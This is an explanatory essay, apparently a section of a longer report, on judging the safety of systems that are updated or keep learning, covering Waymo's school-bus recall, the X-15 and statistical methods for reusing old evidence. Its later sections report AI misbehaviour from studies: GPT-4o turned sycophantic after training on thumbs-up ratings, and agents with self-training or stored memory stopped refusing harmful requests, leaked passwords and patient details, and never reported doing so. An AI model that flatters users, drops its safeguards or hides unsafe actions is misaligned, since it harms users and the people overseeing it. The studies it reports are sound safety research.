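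Interventions, such as hard braking, hide what would have happened without them. In simulation, analysts can avoid this by running the car without its safety monitor, then replaying the same run with the monitor on. Human help has a similar effect. If a remote assistant tells a confused car to wait, the log records that the car waited correctly. Restrictions can also mislead, since a company that keeps its cars off flooded roads will collect no evidence about whether new software can handle floods.

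Developers of language models collect huge numbers of user ratings, which measure how much people like an answer. People often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they can find out whether the advice works, and they may prefer a wrong answer that agrees with them. More ratings make the measurement more precise, but they don't remove this error and could leave developers as uncertain as before about whether the answer is correct.

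### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses.

An update had introduced at least part of the problem. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this with the earlier predictions, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem.

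Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case the company knows of on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children getting off, and a media report about it led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar earlier incidents were likely, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and after validation it updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after all 3,067 vehicles it covered had received the update.

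On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that updates were in place. About two weeks later, the district replied that it had recorded five more violations since then, and put the average at 1.5 a week. At that rate, about three would have been normal for the period, so the count gave no sign of improvement, though some of the cars may still have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

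The weeks after 17 November are a better test. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025), says the district's letter listed 19 violations. By mid-January the total was 24 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The additional five came in roughly five weeks of school, allowing for holidays, when the old rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if nothing had changed, a count of five or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time, so these numbers can't distinguish a modest improvement from none. They do show that the problem was not solved. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours for a joint test, but two or three more violations followed.

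One explanation is that the violations had several causes and the update removed only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, but Waymo did not deploy the August release widely until mid-September. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed down, which doesn't fit Waymo's account of cars that yielded and then drove on.

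An incident on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. From a log that recorded only the violation, the developers might have concluded that a detector needed retraining, although the immediate mistake was the assistant's. The software had flagged its uncertainty by sending the query, and a useful correction might concern what the assistant could see, or what the car should do when the answer conflicts with its sensor data.

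NHTSA is still examining whether the correction was adequate, through a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that it opened on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This doesn't prove that the update failed or made things worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, much less time than the period after it.

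Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. If that is complete, it is strong evidence of a change. At the winter rate of about one violation per school week in Austin, the chance of ten weeks without any would be one in 20,000. But Waymo doesn't say what changed, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. All 519 of Austin's buses have cameras, but in a district without them, the only record of a car passing a bus could be the car's own.

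### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI went through the same cycle much faster in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem got through testing.

OpenAI trains such a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

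An invented example shows how a small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has the weight *w* and the main signal has 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2*w*, flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w* is below 0.4. When *w* is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.69. When *w* is 0.5, the scores are 0.70 and 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery, even though both signals still rate each answer as before.

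OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But a staged release can't expose a bias that its own measurements share, and this result was hardly independent evidence because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training.

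Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' warning was vague and didn't specifically mention sycophancy, but it came from the only part of the process that did not depend on a list of known problems or on users' approval.

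The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI was sure something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to add a trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

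### How long a fix takes

Two further Waymo recall reports give dates for each step. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a car that slowed down for a flooded road but didn't stop.

| Case | First event | First protection | Fix complete | Time from event to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
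| School buses | 22 September 2025 | No restriction in the recall report | 17 November 2025 | 56 days, but violations continued |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits after a review that began on 20 April | 29 June 2026 | 79 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, same day | Still in development on 6 May | At least 16 days |
| GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 (start of rollout) | New system prompt on 27 April | About 29 April 2025 | About 5 days |

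The date of a recall is a poor guide to these times. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is from May 2025 but covers software that predates a November 2024 release.

OpenAI was quick because it could go back to a version it knew well. Waymo chose to correct the new version, which required a diagnosis and more testing. The effect of a delay also depends on how much the system is used. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 16 million miles in the 56 days before the school bus update was complete. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

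A hazard can unfold in seconds, so a child who steps out from behind a bus before the November update depends on what the car can already do, such as detecting people and braking for them. Waymo said in its recall report that these functions kept working while its cars passed the buses, and that no collisions had resulted.

Before an update is ready, a company can restrict how its cars operate. After the flood incident in San Antonio, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day so that its cars would avoid fast roads at risk of flooding. It also temporarily suspended service in the city, according to Transport Topics. Such restrictions need much less diagnosis than a repair, but they work only if the company knows where the danger is. After the first construction-zone incidents, in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to recognise and respond to closures.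 On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time resumed it only after it had begun installing new software.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it fixed the problem with school buses. Waymo declined. Koopman argues that the company should have treated stopped school buses as outside its ODD as soon as it knew that its cars handled them badly, and should have avoided bus routes and stops at the relevant times. This seems reasonable for a fault that occurs at known times and places and could hurt a child, especially after a first correction had not worked. Waymo would have lost several hours of service a day, or less if it had excluded only the streets with bus stops.

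Waymo based its defence on comparisons with human drivers, who also illegally pass school buses more than 7,000 times a year in Austin. Koopman replies that 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars is 12 per 100 cars, against about one per 100 human drivers. His comparison is rough, because a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car and probably meets more buses. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

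## How much old evidence still counts after a change?

A safety record, however accurate, applies only to one version of a system in one set of conditions, so an update meant to reduce ignorance also weakens the evidence people already have. For example, the miles Waymo's cars drove before the August 2025 release could not reveal the school bus fault it introduced.

Frequent updates make this worse. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and receives a new version every month would collect fewer than nine million miles on each version.

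### Keeping the record or discarding it

The simplest policy is to add the new version's miles to the old version's, as if nothing had changed. The opposite is to start again from zero. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to this, since it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider the rule too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so old experience usually keeps some relevance, though it is hard to work out how much.

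Zhao and colleagues base the answer on the assessor's confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which just supports the claim that it is as safe as American drivers. The new version then needs these further fatality-free miles to support the same claim with 95 percent confidence:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
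|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did on its own, because the assessor was 90 percent sure in advance that the old version met a very strict engineering goal and has stated no such belief about the new one. An assessor who has direct reasons to trust the new version should include them in the calculation.

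### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, do include a direct belief about the new situation. In their example, a car has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Let *X*_A and *X*_B be its unknown probabilities of failure per driving scenario in the old and new conditions. The assessor states three beliefs:

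P(*X*_A ≤ *ε*) = *θ*, P(*X*_B ≤ *ε*) = *θ* and P(*X*_B ≤ *X*_A) = *φ*.

The last expresses the "no worse than the existing system" argument mathematically. The example sets *ε* at one failure in 10,000 scenarios, *θ* at 0.8 and *φ* at 0.9. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. As in other uses of CBI, the result is the lowest confidence compatible with the stated beliefs.

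The paper reports that after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this confidence is 0.844 with no winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. By its estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

More winter driving adds less and less. One prior that fits all three beliefs, of a form that Salako and colleagues derive, shows why:

| Share of belief | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
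|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Clean winter driving is evidence against the car being poor in both seasons, and a single clean winter scenario rules out the possibility that it always fails in winter. But no amount of clean winter driving is evidence against the car being perfect in winter and poor in summer. That possibility comes from the assessor's 10 percent doubt about the comparison, and only summer driving can make it less likely.

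This prior also suggests that the published figures are too high for the stated beliefs. With 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, it gives a confidence of 0.847. The guaranteed minimum can't be higher than that, because the stated beliefs permit this prior. With no winter evidence, the guarantee should be 0.827. The paper omits its proof, so its calculation may rest on an unstated assumption. With the corrected figures, the winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, not far from the paper's 120.

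Too much old evidence can even reduce the guarantee. With this prior, confidence peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 0.755 after 10,000. A perfect record that long is more likely to come from a car that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and the stated beliefs allow the car that never fails in winter to be poor in summer. Salako and colleagues find the same reversal for fatality rates, where the most useful amount of old evidence is around 500 million miles. An assessor who thinks an excellent old system is unlikely to become a poor new one has to add that view as a further belief and needs evidence for it.

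The value of 0.9 for *φ* rests on the weather and traffic. Adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving in the example. If the car fails with probability *q*ᵢ in scenarios of type *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the share of such scenarios, its overall failure probability is

*t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ + … + *t*ₙ*q*ₙ.

Moving some driving from high-*q* types to low-*q* types reduces the total. But the argument fails if the engineers have misjudged which types are hard, or if a type becomes harder in summer, for instance because leaves hide pedestrians at the kerb.

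### When the software changes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the car stays the same and only its surroundings change, and they leave software updates to future work. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues had already studied new software that does the same job in the same environment, such as a replacement for the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

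Suppose that the old software is known to fail with probability *p*_A each time it has to act. Before any tests of the new software, the highest expected failure probability compatible with a confidence *φ* that it is no worse is

1 − *φ*(1 − *p*_A).

With *p*_A at 0.001 and *φ* at 0.9, this is about 0.10, or a hundred times the old rate, because the remaining 10 percent allows for software that always fails. A few tests without a failure greatly reduce how much that possibility adds to the figure. In a similar example, the assessor is only 99 percent sure that the old software fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Ten demands without a failure reduce the figure for the new software from 0.11 to 0.005, and 1,000 such demands reduce it to 0.00104.

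Further testing hardly lowers the figure, which never falls below 0.001, because the stated beliefs allow the old software to be exactly at its limit and the new software to be exactly as good. The assessor can get below this floor with evidence that the old software may have no faults. If the assessor is 50 percent confident that it has none, 10,000 clean demands bring the figure down to 0.000037. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to improved vehicles. Salako and Muhammad mention a 2024 sequel in which prior confidence that a system is fault-free makes earlier operation more useful when data from after the change are scarce.

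Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the probabilities established for the old software as the prior for the new software is optimistic, even for someone who is certain that the new software is no worse. In one of their examples, the old software's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean demands on the new software, reusing the old prior gives an expected failure probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of the worst case of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Part of the old prior covers terrible software, which tests would expose quickly. If the new version is mediocre where the old one would have been terrible, it is no worse, but it is much more likely to pass the tests.

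### Is a retrained network really no worse?

All these results depend on *φ*, so an assessor needs good grounds for choosing it. An assessor has some of the best grounds when the only change is a new independent monitor that can trigger the brakes. The car can then fail to brake only in situations where it would have failed before, so its probability of missing a hazard can't rise. Correcting a known fault gives weaker grounds because corrections sometimes introduce new faults, but a company can check how often its past corrections did so.

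A better component can also make a system worse if its specification is wrong. Waymo's August release may be an example, if the new predictions were more accurate on average. Littlewood and colleagues also note that the Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that its new environment would be no more demanding.

Retraining a network can change its answer on any input, so the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose the old version of a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, the new version misses 80, and 50 of those pedestrians are missed by both. Retraining has then fixed 50 failures and created 30. With a uniform prior for the share of changed results that are improvements, the developers can be about 99 percent sure that the new version is better on average.

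Now suppose that 12 of the 30 new failures involve wheelchair users, and that the old version detected all 40 wheelchair users in the test. The developers still have good evidence that the new version is better on average, but it is clearly worse for wheelchair users. Koopman (2023) raises the same problem with a deliberately extreme example, in which self-driving cars halve the number of road deaths but every remaining victim is a pedestrian.

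Developers can compare the versions separately in each situation, but this requires much more evidence. If they are 98 percent confident in each of eight situations that the new version is no worse, their confidence that this holds in all eight may be as low as 84 percent. Rare situations may also have few test cases. If the new version handles all 30 examples of one situation correctly, its failure rate there could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

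The old detector can help if it keeps running alongside the new one. If the car brakes when either detects a pedestrian, it misses only the 50 people that both detectors miss. The "no worse" argument for missed pedestrians is then almost as strong as for an added monitor. But the car also brakes for both detectors' false alarms, so the argument does not apply to unnecessary braking. The car also needs enough computing power to run two networks.

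*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests using contracts to limit the work after an update. A contract specifies what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must deliver. If a new component meets the same contracts as the old one, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again. This could save much of the work on conventional software around a network. But developers would still have to establish statistically whether the network itself meets a contract such as "detects 99.9 percent of pedestrians within 40 metres".

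Some operators don't control the update. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. A safety case for a fixed version can then lose its basis even if the operator changes nothing. They also warn that "no worse than the baseline" is a weak argument if nobody established that the baseline was safe.

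### Noticing gradual change

The date of an update is known, but traffic, weather, sensors and working habits can change so slowly that nobody knows when the old data stopped applying. Drift tests look for such changes by comparing recent data with earlier data.

The quickest tests compare inputs, such as the share of wet roads or the average brightness of the pictures, so they don't need the right answers. Many of their alarms don't indicate a problem. A system that checks 50 unrelated features a day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, will raise at least one on about 40 percent of days. Input tests can also miss dangerous changes. If pedestrians start to cross the road differently but look the same in each picture, a test on the pictures may detect nothing.

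Safety indicators measure performance instead. An indicator sets a limit on a count over a period, such as "no more than two failures in ten operations". This indicator comes from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), which uses the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. The system has to disengage the network when it can't rely on it, for instance because something hides the markings. This worked in 24 of 32 tests before release, or 75 percent.

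Denney and Pai set the limit at two failures because they wanted to confirm performance somewhat better than that average. But if the true success rate stays at 75 percent, 47 percent of groups of ten will have three or more failures. An operator who investigated every alarm would often find that nothing had changed.

A longer period reduces false alarms. If the limit is 33 failures in 100 operations, an unchanged system exceeds it about 3 percent of the time, and one whose success rate has fallen to 60 percent exceeds it about 91 percent of the time. But the operator may have to wait for 100 operations.

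A running score can respond sooner. Suppose the operator adds 2 points for each failure, subtracts 1 for each success, never lets the score fall below zero, and raises an alarm at 12. If the success rate stays at 75 percent, false alarms come about 380 operations apart on average. If the rate suddenly falls to 60 percent while the score is at zero, the alarm comes after about 41 operations on average. After a fall to 70 percent, it takes about 136. Small declines therefore take longest to notice, and a system can decline in many small steps. Lowering the alarm threshold to 10 shortens the average wait at 60 percent to 32 operations, but false alarms then come about every 206 operations.

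Counts of serious accidents are even slower to show a change. A post on the blog where Koopman and Wagner published their deployment proposal notes that a single incident doesn't necessarily invalidate a safety case. If the case allows for one such incident in 100 million, people have to check the fleet's history to see whether the incident fits that rate or belongs to a trend. At a rate of one event per 100 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would expect about one event a year. Even if the rate hasn't changed, the fleet has a 26 percent chance of two or more events in a year. As with near misses, operators can learn sooner from more common events earlier in the chain leading to an accident, such as a failure to disengage the network.

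### Revising a safety case in operation

Denney and Pai connect such indicators to a model of how accidents happen. In their taxiing example, hidden markings or a faulty controller can make the aircraft leave the centre line and then run off the side of the runway. Several barriers can prevent this, including disengaging the network and, as a last resort, emergency braking. The model combines the probabilities of the initial events with the probabilities that the barriers work, so a change in any of these probabilities changes the estimated probability of an overrun.

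Suppose the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so it lets the network stay engaged until the aircraft has strayed farther than the safety case allows. In the next ten operations, the system breaks the original disengagement requirement four times. Denney and Pai add these results to the 32 tests, which lowers the estimated reliability of the barrier from 24/32 = 0.75 to 30/42 = 0.714. They also raise the estimated probability of hidden markings from 0.05 to 0.067. The estimated probability of an overrun increases from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 1.49.

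The overrun stays in the same risk category, so a safety case that recorded only the category would show no change. The operator then also relaxes the emergency brake. Its estimated reliability becomes 0.96, and the probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which breaches the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual departure from the approved way of operating "practical drift". It can continue for a long time because each relaxation improves the service and nothing bad happens. They therefore insist that the operator keep counting failures against the original requirement, since counting against the relaxed one would hide the change.

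The numbers are illustrative, and ten operations are too few for a precise estimate. Even if reliability had stayed at 75 percent, four or more of the ten operations would fail 22 percent of the time. The tool built for the method uses only the average of each estimate, so it gives no margin of error for the factor of 1.49.

The two updates also seem inconsistent. Denney and Pai infer that markings were hidden on four of the ten occasions, yet they count the other six as successes for the barrier, although it presumably didn't have to act then. If only the four failures counted, its estimated reliability would be 24/36 = 0.67. An operator who wants to revise a safety case in this way needs to record how often each barrier had to act, as well as how often it failed.

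The written argument has to change with the estimates. The tool links each indicator to the claims that depend on it and marks in red those whose limits have not been met. Someone then has to decide whether to restore the barrier, restrict operations or justify a new limit. Denney and Pai expect to automate some revisions and leave others to people. Human review seems especially important when a revision would loosen a limit that the system has just exceeded, because an automatic process could make practical drift part of the approved safety case.

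## What goes wrong when a system learns while it operates?

When an operator relaxes a limit or a company releases an update, other people can review the decision, but a system that learns while it operates changes without waiting for review. The possible failures depend largely on which part of the system changes.

### What the system changes

In adaptive control, a controller adjusts a few numbers in a fixed formula. One of them is usually the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket that launched the Artemis I mission in November 2022, uses this method for steering. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that could only scale the steering response between half and twice its normal strength.

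A robot can also learn a model of how its body moves. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work with a four-legged robot that carries an arm. The network that controls its legs stays frozen. A separate program learns how far the robot's actual motion departs from a simple formula:

next state = prediction of the formula + learned correction.

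The correction applies only to the position and tilt of the body. Using it, the robot guided its hand with an error of about 1 centimetre in simulation and on real hardware. A wrong correction could make the hand miss its target, but it can't change how the legs carry out a command.

A system can also retrain its own weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests models that train themselves on tasks they generate, but these are research systems. Commercial chatbots and driverless taxis mostly get new weights through field updates, as GPT-4o did. Some recommendation systems come closer to online learning because they retrain continuously on users' clicks.

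AI systems with stored memory are already in everyday use. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's computer with access to files and passwords, writes notes to plain text files and reads them in later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites Microsoft's instructions for managing what 365 Copilot remembers. These models' weights stay the same, but any text in a model's prompt, including stored notes, can affect its answer.

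| What changes | What the system gains | How far its behaviour can move |
|---|---|---|
| Control gains | Steady handling when the vehicle differs from its design | As far as the limits on the gains allow |
| Model of its own motion | More precise movement without retraining | As far as the controller relies on the model |
| Network weights | New skills | Any output can change |
| Stored memory | Knowledge of a user and of past tasks | Anything the underlying model can already do |

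### The X-15

Even a system that adjusts only a few gains can fail badly. The X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, climbed from dense air almost into space and back within minutes. A control surface has little effect in thin air, so the controller needs a high gain there, but the same gain is dangerous in dense air.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that a controller with gain *g* corrects an error *e* with a surface whose effectiveness is *b*. After one correction, the error is

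*e*′ = (1 − *gb*)*e*.

If *gb* is 0.8, a fifth of the error remains. If the air thickens and *b* quadruples while *g* stays the same, *gb* is 3.2 and the new error is −2.2*e*. The aircraft has overshot by more than twice the original error, and the next correction will overshoot by even more.

The pilot set the control gain in two of the three X-15s, while an adaptive controller set it in the third. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The designers therefore didn't need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance. The system was highly reliable over 65 flights, and during re-entry it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controllers did.

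But the controller adjusted its gain using one signal, which other things could distort. On one flight, electrical noise drove the gains so low that the pilot switched to manual control of the small steering rockets. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the telltale oscillation, so the gain rose too high. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, so a violent oscillation in pitch left them unable to control roll. The pilot briefly lost control of roll this way on two flights.

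On 15 November 1967, an electrical arc in an experiment on the wing of an X-15 disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. The experiment had flown before, but only at lower altitudes. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs what followed. The pilot, Michael Adams, had no reliable control during the disturbance, and the aircraft went into a spin. It came out of the spin about half a minute later, diving upside down. Within seven seconds the adaptive controller was driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up. Adams died. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

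Adaptation was only one of the causes. Barshi and colleagues also blame the ground controllers, who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good while their data showed signs of trouble, and the failure to test the experiment at high altitude. They think the final oscillation, which produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the adaptive controller when taking manual control, as the procedure required.

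Engineers already knew about this tendency to oscillate and considered it harmless on its own. In NASA (2015), the control engineer Jeb Orr explains that a classical technique for predicting such oscillations was important in understanding the accident, and that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the controller's abnormal behaviour with a detailed computer model, but they did so after the accident, when they knew what to look for.

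### Forgetting

A system can also learn something correctly and then lose it. Suppose that a car estimates how hard it can brake and updates the estimate after every stop:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (observed value − old estimate).

After a long winter on snow, the car's estimate of its braking deceleration is 2 m/s², which is right for snow. Then the roads dry out and each stop gives 7 m/s². After 30 such stops, the estimate is 6.8 m/s², and only 4 percent of its weight comes from the winter. On the first snowy day of the next winter, the car calculates that it can stop from 60 km/h in about 20 metres, but it needs 69.

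Learning more slowly would not solve this, because a single estimate can't be right for both snow and dry roads. If the car gave all its stops equal weight, its estimate would lie between the correct values for snow and dry roads and be wrong for both. Keeping a separate estimate for each condition would help, but only if the car can tell which condition it is in.

Zhang and colleagues face the same problem with their robot. It responded differently to the same commands depending on whether the sideways force on it was 0, 30 or 60 newtons, and the learning program could not observe that force. Their method gives less weight to observations that seem to come from unusual conditions. This protects the estimate for normal operation, but the robot learns little about how it responds when pushed.

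Most of a neural network's weights serve several skills at once. Training on new examples changes weights that an old skill also depends on, and nothing in the new data moves them back. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is hard to notice during operation because the forgotten skill is one the system hasn't used recently.

### Losing safety training

Later learning can weaken a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had two small models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models created, and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training went on. At least one of the models started as a base model, which has not yet had the usual safety training, so losing that training cannot explain all of the decline.

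A clearer case in the same study is a system that learns to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures. Before this practice, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it did neither.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes the same erosion of safety even after ordinary training on harmless examples. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour can counteract it, but too many make the model refuse harmless questions as well. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still recognise harmful requests from the model's internal activity after refusals have declined. This suggests that the model still represents the distinction, but that the distinction has less influence on its answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) addresses this loss with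 methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones.

Memory can have a similar effect even though no weights change. Shao and colleagues gave a large coding model three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it write down the strategies that had worked. They then asked it for harmful code:

| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
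|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Fewer than half of the lost refusals led to a successful attack, but successful attacks became about 34 times as common. The test compared an agent with memory to one without, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies from that of a longer prompt.

### Harmless memories

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines how safety changes as ordinary memories build up. In one imagined case, an assistant in a medical practice has stored notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes details about the first patient in its reply. Nobody has attacked the system, and every note was correct when the assistant saved it.

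To measure this, they fed simulated office assistants about 4,000 messages from an invented medical practice or university office. After every 200 messages, they used a copy of the memory to answer the same 40 test requests, so only the memory changed between tests. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe, the same model gave a safe answer without memory, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory.

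The violation rate generally rose with the amount of memory. It reached 30 to 50 percent for designs that searched the whole history or combined old notes into summaries. A design that kept mainly recent messages stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Summaries also introduced new errors. In one example, the memory condensed two emailed promises of severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another, into a range. The assistant then promised a third employee £20,000, which nobody had approved.

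These rates are much higher than an office could expect, because the test requests came from a pool that had caused at least one violation in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend mostly remained when the messages arrived in random order, which suggests that the amount of stored material is the main cause.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues then tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with 20 tasks that a software developer might delegate. Each task involved files containing made-up passwords, which the agent could read but should never reveal. Adding as many as 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, routine notes made agents reveal passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. This supports the idea that the volume of text alone can weaken safety, although the notes also mentioned configuration files and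 services, which may have made passwords seem like routine material. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate reached 10 percent (two tasks) on OpenClaw and 30 percent (six tasks) on SecLaw, a difference that may be partly due to chance. No agent pointed out in any of the tests that it had done something unsafe.

### When outputs become data

The agents in those 20 tasks were following notes they had written themselves, so their own earlier output had become part of the evidence for what to do. For example, one agent set up a routine to check whether a service was working and saved the steps. In a later session it found the note, followed it and exposed the passwords.

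This kind of feedback loop can make a system more confident without giving it any new information. Suppose a car's training data contain ten bright, flat shapes at the roadside, nine of them signs and one a pedestrian with a reflective board. The car estimates a 10 percent chance that the next such shape is a pedestrian, labels it a sign and adds that label to its data. After doing this 90 times, the car has data with one pedestrian in 100 shapes, and its estimate has fallen to 1 percent. If 30 of the 90 were actually pedestrians, the correct figure would be 31 percent.

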